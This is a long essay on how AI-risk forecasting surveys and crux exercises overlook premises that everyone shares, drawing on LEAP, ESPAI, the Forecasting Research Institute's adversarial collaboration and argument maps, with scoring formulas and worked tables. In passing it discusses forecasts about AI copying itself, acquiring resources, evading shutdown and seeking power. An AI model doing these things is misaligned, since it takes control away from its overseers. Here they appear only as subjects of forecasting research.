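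Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

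Someone who held this view could answer the LEAP question, but the answer would be misleading. Because the scenarios concern capabilities, that person might reasonably expect most panellists to choose "rapid". A reader would then probably group that person with people who expect a takeoff, although they disagree with each other about what rapid progress would do to the world. The "growing chasm" would not show up, because every panellist has to combine checkable and open-ended tasks into one judgement.

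Another LEAP question suits people who consider AI a normal technology much better. The institute asked panellists to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. The median expert chose a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press, and a 15% chance that it would matter no more than a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder. People who see AI as normal can choose electricity, and people who expect a takeoff can choose something larger. The question also covers both capability and adoption, since an invention that nobody uses has no impact.

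### How the 2026 surveys use these scenarios

LEAP's later waves made more use of the idea of rapid progress. In the eighth, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in June 2026, panellists estimated when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. In the ninth, in May and June 2026, forecasters had to consider particular scenarios of AI progress for many of the questions about risks, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The tenth covered benefits, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes what forecasters thought rapid progress might do for health and wealth.

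By comparing estimates under different scenarios, the institute could partly measure "the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". This is a good use of an explicit supposition, and it works even if every panellist expects the same speed of progress.

However, the comparison tests only the premise that varies between the scenarios. If forecasters expect more cybercrime with rapid progress than with slow progress, the difference shows how much they think speed matters. To test the view that adoption matters more, the institute would need at least two scenarios with the same capabilities, one in which companies and governments hand over important work to AI within a couple of years and another in which they take twenty. If the forecasts differed more between these two than between slow and rapid progress, speed of progress would be the wrong focus for the survey.

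Some survey designers choose questions with a particular account of takeoff in mind. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI says that a forecasting survey by AI Digest helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities and to serious risks. LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, had a similar purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the institute designed the wave's questions around some experts' expectation that AI-driven improvements in AI development will cause an explosion of capabilities.

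The questions did not require anyone to believe in such an explosion. Panellists predicted AI's score on a test of hard programming problems, the capacity of the largest data centres, and the year in which three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion. Someone who doubts there will be an explosion can answer with a low number or a late date. The forecasts can also be proved wrong. The median expert expected the programming score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

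Readers cannot tell from a forecast of this kind which theory the forecaster holds. The institute found that panellists with similar forecasts sometimes disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring more people. The institute could see this only because it had also asked panellists to explain their answers.

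### The case for short questions

Survey designers can reasonably reply that they need a shared vocabulary. Grace and colleagues estimated that the typical participant took 16 minutes to complete ESPAI. Explaining four readings of "goal" and three kinds of agent before each scenario would have left time for very few scenarios, and many respondents might have given up.

The number of possible scenarios grows even faster than the number of definitions. If a survey separates progress in software, science, writing, robotics and driving, and allows each to be slow, moderate or rapid, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible futures. The LEAP author who answered the forum post called this a trade-off between parsimony and completeness, and suggested judging LEAP as a "portfolio of questions". This is a strong reply, because a respondent whose view the three scenarios distort can express it more accurately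 in the question about electricity and the printing press. But the second question helps only readers who look at both results, and a newspaper is likely to quote only one.

Survey designers can also ask about an assumption directly. The best example is the set of eleven traits that Grace and colleagues added to ESPAI in 2023. Many arguments about AI risk depend on the assumption that future systems will be hard to predict or will seek power, and respondents could now say how likely such traits were. The results were informative partly because respondents rated the traits so differently. Although 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", the median respondent thought power-seeking less likely than not.

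The ESPAI item about finding unexpected ways to achieve goals doesn't specify whose goals. A system has this trait if it finds a surprising way to do what its user asked, or to get something its user never wanted. Almost anyone who has watched a computer play chess could agree with the item on the first reading, so the 82.3% figure is little evidence of how many researchers expect AI systems to have goals of their own. ESPAI could measure this by adding a trait such as "pursue goals that no person gave them".

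Open questions can help survey designers decide which assumptions to ask about. In one wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to list cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. Designers could also ask respondents which words in the questionnaire they would not have used, and why. A reader of the institute's announcement similarly suggested ending each survey with an optional question for any other thoughts. Panellists already explain each forecast, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, but that is different from being invited to criticise the question.

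## Why crux exercises pass over shared premises

In a double crux session, participants set aside any claim they both accept. Ruth and Omar disagree about pausing AI development, but both expect a takeoff, so they would drop that claim and go back to arguing about how long the takeoff will last. Yet Ruth might well stop supporting a pause if she learned there would be no takeoff, which makes the claim a crux for her in the ordinary sense.

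Leaving out shared premises makes sense for people who want to settle a dispute, because they gain little by debating what they both believe. The resulting list shows where their views differ, but it can easily be mistaken for a list of everything those views depend on.

Forecasting-based exercises don't have to drop claims that participants agree on. They can score every claim, and whether a shared premise gets noticed then depends on the scoring method.

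### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes such an exercise, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%.

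Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each event c, participants gave its probability and their estimate of the risk if it happened. The institute then worked out what they should think if it didn't happen:

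risk if not c = (risk now − P(c) × risk if c) / (1 − P(c))

The groups barely converged. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI as the reason, not anything a sceptic had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

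The strongest crux was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer would, on average, remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

The groups also shared a major premise. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The institute learned this from a separate survey of long-term outcomes, which it added at a participant's suggestion. None of the 37 crux questions covered it. That omission was reasonable because the institute wanted early signs of danger, which a question about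 2100 cannot provide.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, later returned to adversarial collaboration on AI risk in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

### Scoring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. "Value of information" measures how far one person expects to move on learning the answer:

value of information = P(c) × D(risk if c, risk now) + (1 − P(c)) × D(risk if not c, risk now)

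D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability p is from another, q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The base-10 logarithms give more weight to changes in small probabilities, since the institute wanted a change from 0.1% to 0.2% to usually matter more than one from 15% to 18%. In its example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives some event a 35% chance. If the event happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. The value of information is then 0.0045, or about 2% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

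"Value of discrimination" is two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer to a question. Disagreement is D(p, q) + D(q, p), where p and q are their risk estimates. A positive score makes the question a convergent crux, whose answer should bring them closer together. A negative score makes it a divergent crux. The two people often give c different probabilities, so the institute combines these into one using the geometric mean of their odds.

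### When both sides give a claim the same probability

Suppose a worried camp and a sceptical camp both give a claim the probability P. Each camp's present estimate of the risk must be the average of what it would think if the claim were true and if it were false:

worried now = P × (worried if true) + (1 − P) × (worried if false)

sceptics now = P × (sceptics if true) + (1 − P) × (sceptics if false)

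Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

gap now = P × (gap if true) + (1 − P) × (gap if false)

The right-hand side is the gap they should expect after learning whether the claim is true, so on average the gap stays the same. This holds for the signed gap, which becomes negative if the sceptics end up more worried than the worried camp. The expected size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is never smaller than the current gap, and it is larger if one answer would reverse the camps.

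The table compares a claim c that both camps accept with a claim d that they dispute. All the numbers are invented.

| | Shared claim c | Disputed claim d |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, worried camp | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability, sceptics | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Worried camp's risk if true / if false | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.02 |
| Sceptics' risk if true / if false | 0.02 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.02 |
| Risk now, worried camp | 0.365 | 0.324 |
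| Risk now, sceptics | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| Gap now | 0.347 | 0.266 |
| Expected gap after learning the answer | 0.347 | 0 |

The camps agree about what d would mean and disagree only about whether it is true, so learning the answer ends their dispute. Learning whether c is true leaves the gap between them unchanged on average. The gap widens slightly to 0.38 if c is true and shrinks to 0.05 if c is false, and the two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

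So most of the dispute would disappear if c were false, yet c scores zero because both camps think this equally unlikely.

Shared claims fare no better under the institute's logarithmic measure. The measure is convex, so if a pair of estimates splits into two possible later pairs that average out to the original, the average disagreement cannot fall, and it can rise even when the same camp has the higher estimate throughout. A claim to which two people give the same probability therefore always has a value of discrimination of zero or less.

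The institute's results fit this. The two groups had the same median probability for three of the 37 events: 5% for a solution to the alignment problem, 5% for a question about public concern, and 20% for a large partisan divide over AI. The median pair's score was negative for the first two and zero for the third. Individual opponents could still disagree when the medians were equal, and the alignment question was the best convergent crux for two of the 121 possible pairs.

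The alignment question is a real counterpart of claim c. If researchers had found a solution that worked in principle by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The question was among the concerned group's five most informative about events before 2030, but it scored below zero for bringing the groups together.

The strongest crux, by contrast, worked because people disagreed about how likely it was. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

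| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The combined probability is about 22%, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, down from the current 22.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points.) The whole reduction comes from replacing Yael's 31.5% with a lower figure. If Blake had also said 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points.

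If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart than before. They would converge on average because METR is more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael less worried.

### Premises held at 90%, 99% and 100%

Value of information treats shared premises better, because it needs only one person. In the invented example, the worried camp's estimate would rise from 0.365 to 0.40 if c were true and fall to 0.05 if it were false. The average movement is 0.9 × 0.035 + 0.1 × 0.315, or 0.063. In general:

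expected movement = 2 × P × (1 − P) × (difference between risk if true and risk if false)

This contains the same P(1 − P) as the variance of a yes/no survey item, and it shrinks in the same way as people become more certain:

| Probability of c | Expected movement | Value of information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.063 | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A score of 4.7% would be excellent, because the concerned group's best question among those due to resolve by 2030 had a median of only 2.4%. That question was whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. An exercise that ranked claims by value of information could therefore rank first a premise that everyone gives a 90% probability, even though its value of discrimination is zero or negative.

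At 99% the same premise would look unremarkable, though the conclusion would depend on it just as much. At 100% the institute's formula for the risk if the event does not happen becomes zero divided by zero, so the forecasts give no information about what the person would think without the premise. Finding that out would require separately asking the person to drop the premise.

Rosenberg and colleagues also listed "red flags" and "green flags", events that would greatly change someone's estimate, however unlikely they are. This approach suits shared premises best, because the size of the change doesn't shrink as confidence in the premise grows. Even if the worried camp were 99% confident in a premise, its turning out to be false would still count as a green flag, because they would then worry much less.

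All these scores depend on conditional estimates, which can be unstable. The institute twice asked participants to suppose that, before 2030, there were two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if this happened. When participants had an hour to think, the median was 17%, below what the group believed without any such incidents. One participant said 90% and another 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that there is little evidence on whether people make such forecasts well.

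Like a survey, a crux exercise can score only the premises that somebody has turned into questions. The forum post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes the institute's method as asking people many conditional questions about the same outcome and comparing which conditions matter to whom. In 2023, the ideas for questions came from the 22 participants, the institute's staff and some AI experts.

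### Conditional trees

The institute's other method for finding informative questions starts with one person's view and needs no opponent. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. They then named events that would shift this estimate significantly, and arranged a few of them in a tree showing how much each would raise or lower the risk.

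The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged how much they would learn from each and, for comparison, from ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a failed response, reached 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

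McCaslin and colleagues did not exclude claims that everyone accepts, so their method could in principle find a shared premise. But interviewees had to choose events they thought at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The failure of a premise therefore qualified only if the interviewee was at most 90% sure of the premise. Someone who was 95% sure could name the premise itself as an event, but learning that it is true would change little. In the invented example, the worried camp's estimate would rise from 0.38 to 0.40.

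A 10% threshold is reasonable for choosing warning signs, because policymakers have little use for a list of things that will almost certainly not happen. It also removes the premises people feel surest of, which they are least likely to examine on their own.

The choice of interviewees can also leave a shared premise unchallenged. The institute looked for people with every combination of high or low estimated risk and short or long timelines, where "long" meant more than 30 years until transformative AI or AGI. That should produce a good range of opinion on when such AI will arrive, but it doesn't ensure that anyone in the sample doubts it will arrive at all.

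### Maps of the argument

A written map of an argument doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can show every step from the starting assumptions to the conclusion, including those everybody accepts. Two well-known maps of the AI risk debate differ in how they treat these accepted steps.

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) is a diagram with commentary, in which boxes contain hypotheses and arrows show how one bears on another. The boxes cover questions such as whether the first AGI will be a single goal-directed agent, whether AI will improve itself, and whether its abilities will jump suddenly. The diagram also includes Drexler's alternative to the single agent, a collection of services.

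Cottier and Shah set out to map hypotheses that were both important and controversial, so they selected boxes much as a crux exercise selects claims. But they also named some important premises that they had left out because these seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers:

- Orthogonality: an AI system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
- Complexity of value: no short, simple description captures what people care about.
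- Goodhart's curse: a system that pushes hard on an imperfect measure of what people want tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong.
- Deployment: people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic.

From that short list, an outsider who rejects orthogonality, as some philosophers do, can see at once that their objection doesn't belong in any of the diagram's boxes. They couldn't have learned this from any of the institute's scores. The list gives only examples, though, and Cottier and Shah could include only premises they had noticed.

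The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and others presented in a series of posts in 2021, expanded the diagram into a software model. Users can enter probabilities and see how they affect the result. The model also starts earlier than the diagram, with the different ways researchers might reach HLMI and estimates of whether and when each could succeed. It then covers takeoff, the goals that trained systems might acquire, and how those systems might cause a catastrophe.

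MTAIR therefore includes a probability that HLMI arrives, even if all its users consider that nearly certain. Someone can lower this probability from 95% to 30% and see how far the estimated risk falls, as in the invented case of the five respondents who shared a mistake.

But users can change the model's numbers more easily than its structure. The model's routes to catastrophe all require HLMI, so a user who sets the probability of HLMI to zero gets no catastrophe. Someone who expects people to gradually lose control to many AI systems, each well short of HLMI, couldn't represent that view by changing the numbers.

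## How an undisputed premise comes to light

Before anyone can add a premise to a questionnaire, a list of cruxes or a map of an argument, someone has to notice it. People often notice one when an answer doesn't fit the question. A respondent complains about the wording, two versions of a question get very different answers, or people from elsewhere turn out not to share the premise. Some organisations also look for hidden assumptions on purpose, and occasionally an unexpected event exposes one.

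### Objections in the comment box

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a two-question survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. The recipients belonged to organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, and 44 of them replied.

The second question asked how likely it was that the future would turn out far worse than it might have, because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Bensinger added an optional field for "Comments / questions / objections to the framing / etc.", and 26 of the 44 wrote something in it. Three of them gave a second number for a different reading of the question:

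| Answer | Answer on another reading | What the respondent had noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | The question also covers futures in which nobody builds advanced AI |
| 56% | 38% | The people deploying AI may want things that are bad for the future |
| 96% | 85% | If the people deploying AI don't care what it does, the result may not count as "unintended" |

The first comment concerns a premise much like "there will be a takeoff". The respondent reasoned that humanity might need advanced AI to get close to the best possible future. If so, a world that never built it would fall far short, and in a trivial sense the reason would be that AI systems weren't doing what people wanted. Most people who read the question probably assumed it was about a world with advanced AI.

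The second respondent had noticed that the question treats the wishes of whoever deploys an AI system as a stand-in for what is good. If those wishes are bad, a disobedient system could make the future better. The respondent gave 56% as the answer to what they thought Bensinger meant and 38% as the answer to the literal question.

Another respondent answered 2% but explained that they did not doubt people would achieve AGI, which they considered about 94% likely. Bensinger had not asked for that probability and nobody else volunteered one, so the survey does not show how many of the other 43 shared this confidence.

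One respondent gave only ranges, 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second, and called this a "semi-objection". They explained that their estimates were too unstable for a single number and that they were much happier saying the problem was among the most important in the world. Bensinger published the ranges with the other answers but left them off the chart, which could show only single points.

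If the three people in the table had given their second numbers instead, the mean answer to the second question would have fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points, from about 40%. Their comments are more useful as clues to how the other respondents may have read the question. If many of them also counted futures without advanced AI, the mean on the narrower reading could be much lower. The comments don't show how many did, because 18 people left the field blank and most of the rest wrote about something else.

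Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates of the risk left more substantive comments, so the objections may not be typical. People also write in a blank field only what comes to mind. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2024 that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction, while about 17% had picked it from a list in a YouGov poll.

The survey also tested a consensus that Bensinger had predicted in 2017, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would see a more than 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. The survey's first question was close to this claim. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, only 11 put the chance above 10%. Bensinger thought opinion had probably shifted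 since 2017, but also that the original prediction now looked doubtful.

### Answering a different question

In an interview, people can reject a question and answer a better one. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, and asked the 17 specialists what the first one would look like. Participants often called this a dumb definition or said another question was more interesting, then answered the question they preferred.

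Many objected that AI does not improve at every kind of task at the same rate. Richard Ngo pointed out that AI was already very good at short tasks and got worse as tasks got longer. Ngo expected a system to publish theoretical physics papers before it could work alone for a month. Ryan Greenblatt estimated around a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human work would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.

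These answers cast doubt on the premise, implied by the phrase "human-level AI", that AI will reach the human level at everything at about the same time. ESPAI's definition of HLMI invites the same assumption. Some of the people who estimated when HLMI would arrive may have shared Ngo's objection, but they could not express it in a year or a percentage.

Participants also challenged the interviewer's own assumptions. The interviewer asked them which research would reduce the risk most, and to consider whether that research might speed up AI development. Many rejected that way of thinking because almost any useful safety research could speed it up. By the end of the project, they had persuaded the interviewer that work on understanding AI better was good on average.

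An interview is a good way to expose a premise that the interviewer holds and the participants don't. If both hold it, probably neither will bring it up, as with two people in a double crux session. Everyone in this sample was at least somewhat persuaded of existential risk. Nobody from MIRI was available, and the interviewer considered this a particular problem because many participants criticised MIRI.

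Changing the questions also makes the answers harder to count. The interviewer revised the questions as the project went on, and participants understood them in different ways. When the write-up reports that four people held a view, at least four held it and thought it worth raising. The other 13 may have disagreed, or they may have agreed without mentioning it, as one would expect with a premise they all took for granted.

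### What happens to "never" and "other"

Even when a respondent objects, the analyst has to decide what to do with the objection. Some respondents to ESPAI's timing questions, which asked for a number of years, wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the largest number anyone else had given in 2022, and with 100 million years in 2023.

This rule is sensible for computing an average forecast. A respondent assigned a date 100 million years away counts as giving HLMI practically no chance this century, which is presumably what they meant, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact figure did not affect the results. But the rule records a rejection of the question as a very late date, and readers of the average curve cannot tell the two apart.

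Very few people seem to have written "never". Adamczewski gives the average of the raw answers, which would be at least a million years if 1% of them were "never". The highest average, for the year by which full automation of labor would be 90% likely, was about 1.01 million years, so at most about 1% of answers to that question were "never". The average for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years. A single "never" among the roughly 850 answers to that version would have raised the average above 100,000 years, so there cannot have been any.

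That is nearly unanimous agreement on a premise that the question did not directly ask about. But respondents who doubted it had to type "never" in a box meant for numbers, and some might have typed 500 instead. The other half of the sample gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Their answers can't distinguish someone who thought HLMI would never arrive from someone who expected it in 60 years, because both would have entered zeros.

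For some other questions, Grace and colleagues dropped answers that didn't fit the scale. They asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, with options from "much slower" to "much faster", plus "other". They excluded the 29 people who chose "other" and analysed the remaining 675. The excluded group was nearly as large as the group that chose "much slower", which had about 32 people. The excluded people could include some who wanted AI progress to stop altogether, and some who thought that what AI companies build matters more than how fast they build it.

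Grace and colleagues also excluded "I don't understand" from the answers about the traits of future AI systems, as they did with the eleven scenarios. This removed between 2 and 18 of roughly 650 answers per trait.

The case for ESPAI's methods is fairly strong. The exclusions are small, and Grace and colleagues list them all, so anyone can check them. They dropped about 1,350 of nearly 17,800 sets of answers about timing, mostly because these were incomplete or logically impossible, such as giving AI a lower probability of being able to do something by a later date. At least 90% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts also tested questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey.

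A high answer rate may seem to show that respondents accept a question's premise, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often answer questions they consider faulty. In one survey, the only mandatory question was about the long-run effects of HLMI, and it began by asking respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They could assume this without believing it, so the 100% answer rate does not show how many believed it.

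AI Impacts tested new questions aloud with AI researchers, computer science students and others it could interview. These testers were well placed to notice a confusing phrase but less likely to question something most of their field believes.

Some people who reject a survey's assumptions may never start it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected from the research, such as drawing attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to estimate how common such objections are, but a comment box inside the survey would not have reached those two.

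### Two questions about full automation

A survey can also expose a hidden assumption by asking what seems to be the same question in two ways. ESPAI's best example is the gap between its forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor. HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task, and full automation requires the same for every occupation. For both forecasts, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Yet Grace and colleagues report forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, almost seventy years apart. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

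It also appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent asked for years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of full automation within 70. Among those asked for probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they point out that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and only the full automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last occupations that machines could take over.

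One assumption that might explain the gap is that a machine able to do every task could also do every job. Many arguments about AI and the economy need this premise, which sounds almost true by definition. But a surgeon's job also includes deciding which task comes next, noticing when the plan has gone wrong and taking over from a colleague halfway through. If respondents did not count these as tasks, they could expect HLMI decades before full automation without contradicting themselves.

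Respondents may also have thought of computer work when they read "every task", whereas truck drivers and surgeons reminded them of physical work. The hidden assumption would then be about which tasks count. Or the word "occupation" may have made them think of laws, unions and customers, even though they were told to ignore adoption.

The gap does not show which explanation is right, but a follow-up question could help: "Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Which occupations, if any, could they still not do, and why?" Respondents who answered "none" would accept the premise, and the others would explain what they thought was missing. If most of the occupations that people named as the last to go were physical jobs, the second explanation would be more plausible.

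Adamczewski found that the answers about full automation by 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, while the HLMI answers never split so sharply. That would make sense if some respondents thought occupations were just bundles of tasks and others did not.

Adamczewski also found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date, and recommends combining the two, which gives a median of 2073. A single figure is useful for a headline and stops people from picking the date they like. But a reader who sees only 2073 will not learn that the answers depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs.

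Changing the wording can reveal an assumption only if the versions differ on it. For instance, both definitions assume that it makes sense to compare a machine with a human worker on price and quality, so comparing the two definitions cannot test that assumption.

### Asking people elsewhere

People from another group may question something that everyone in the first group accepts. In Field's survey, for example, academics had far more faith in an off switch than safety researchers did. Similarly, Rose needed data from towns outside Scotland to find any relation between soft water and heart disease.

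Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, argue that public surveys about AI are prone to Western assumptions about ethics and society. They reviewed 44 papers and ran a pilot survey with 282 people in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Their best example comes from preparing the pilot. They wanted to ask people to write down "a story that you heard from someone" about the benefits of AI, and another about its risks. When they reviewed the draft with people who knew countries where none of the team had lived, they learned that in Japan a "story" could be either a factual event or a rumour. A researcher who missed this might have compared Japanese gossip with British news reports and concluded that the two countries had different experiences of AI.

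Tahaei and colleagues found that 38 of the 44 papers did not report testing their materials before collecting data. In 11 papers, no author worked in the countries under study, although, as Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge, authors may have been born or have lived elsewhere. Many survey teams therefore had little chance of discovering a local misunderstanding, but these figures don't measure how often one existed. Tahaei and colleagues ran their own pilot in English and recruited people through an online platform, so they left out many of the people most likely to find the questions strange.

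The strongest examples of this method come from experiments on behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Students in rich countries usually offered close to half and often refused offers below a fifth, so it was easy to assume that people everywhere had roughly this sense of fairness. In the 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average, compared with 48% in a similar experiment in Los Angeles, and refused only one of 21 offers. Many seemed to think that being the second player was just bad luck.

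ESPAI has an international sample, but all its respondents publish at the same few venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The two groups differ widely on the date, but they may well share the same picture of what HLMI is.

To test that premise, a survey would need people who know about AI but learned about it differently, such as factory engineers, economists or hospital managers who have tried to introduce it. If they disagree with the premise, that is only a reason to examine it more closely, because they may have misunderstood the question or be wrong.

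### Listing assumptions on purpose

Intelligence agencies have a procedure called the key assumptions check for finding assumptions that everyone on a team shares. A 2009 US government primer describes it roughly as follows. Analysts write down their current conclusion and then every premise it needs, including those nobody has stated. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, how confident they are in it, and what would make it fail. They keep the premises that the conclusion would not hold without.

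The primer's example is the search for a sniper who terrorised the Washington area in October 2002. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The police eventually arrested two black males in a dark blue car, one of them an army veteran. A list of these assumptions made during the search could have shown that there was little evidence for the van or the lone attacker, but not that the assumption about military training was right and the one about the van was wrong.

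RAND, an American research organisation, developed a similar method, assumption-based planning, for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions that are "load-bearing", meaning the plan would have to change considerably if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail while the plan is in force. For each one, they choose signposts, events that would warn them of trouble, and plan actions to protect the assumption and to prepare for its failure. James Dewar, who led much of this work, suggested finding unstated assumptions by asking why anyone would take each action in a plan.

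Survey designers could do the same with their items. "How long will takeoff last?" is worth asking only if takeoff is reasonably likely, so "there will be a takeoff" goes on the list. This premise matters to Ruth's position, because she supports a pause in AI development but might not if no takeoff were coming. It would stay on the list no matter how many people agreed with it. ESPAI's instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption suggests that its designers had already done some of this.

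Both methods avoid the central weakness of crux exercises, which discard any premise that everyone accepts. But there is little evidence on how well they work. In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, David Mandel and colleagues complained that nobody knew how much such techniques reduced bias or random error. They also warned that a technique designed to cure overconfidence could make analysts underconfident, and that users would have no way of telling.

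The famous examples are weak evidence that listing assumptions helps teams find them, since people chose those examples after learning which assumptions had failed. A fair test would give two groups of teams the same material, ask only one group to list its assumptions, and count how many important assumptions each group found before anyone knew the outcome. It should also count how often the teams that made lists gave up a true assumption.

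Even a good procedure depends on who takes part. A team of AI researchers will list only the premises its members can imagine being false, so it makes sense to include someone from outside the field. It helps if that person's job is to ask obvious questions, because a guest who wants to seem well informed may not ask them.

### AlphaGo and the literal genie

Sometimes events expose a premise that no procedure had caught. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan recalled that many people then expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look more like AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. A few years later, language models had taken its place. Filan wondered whether people were now making the same mistake, and guessed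 that AGI would differ from language models about as much as those models differ from AlphaGo.

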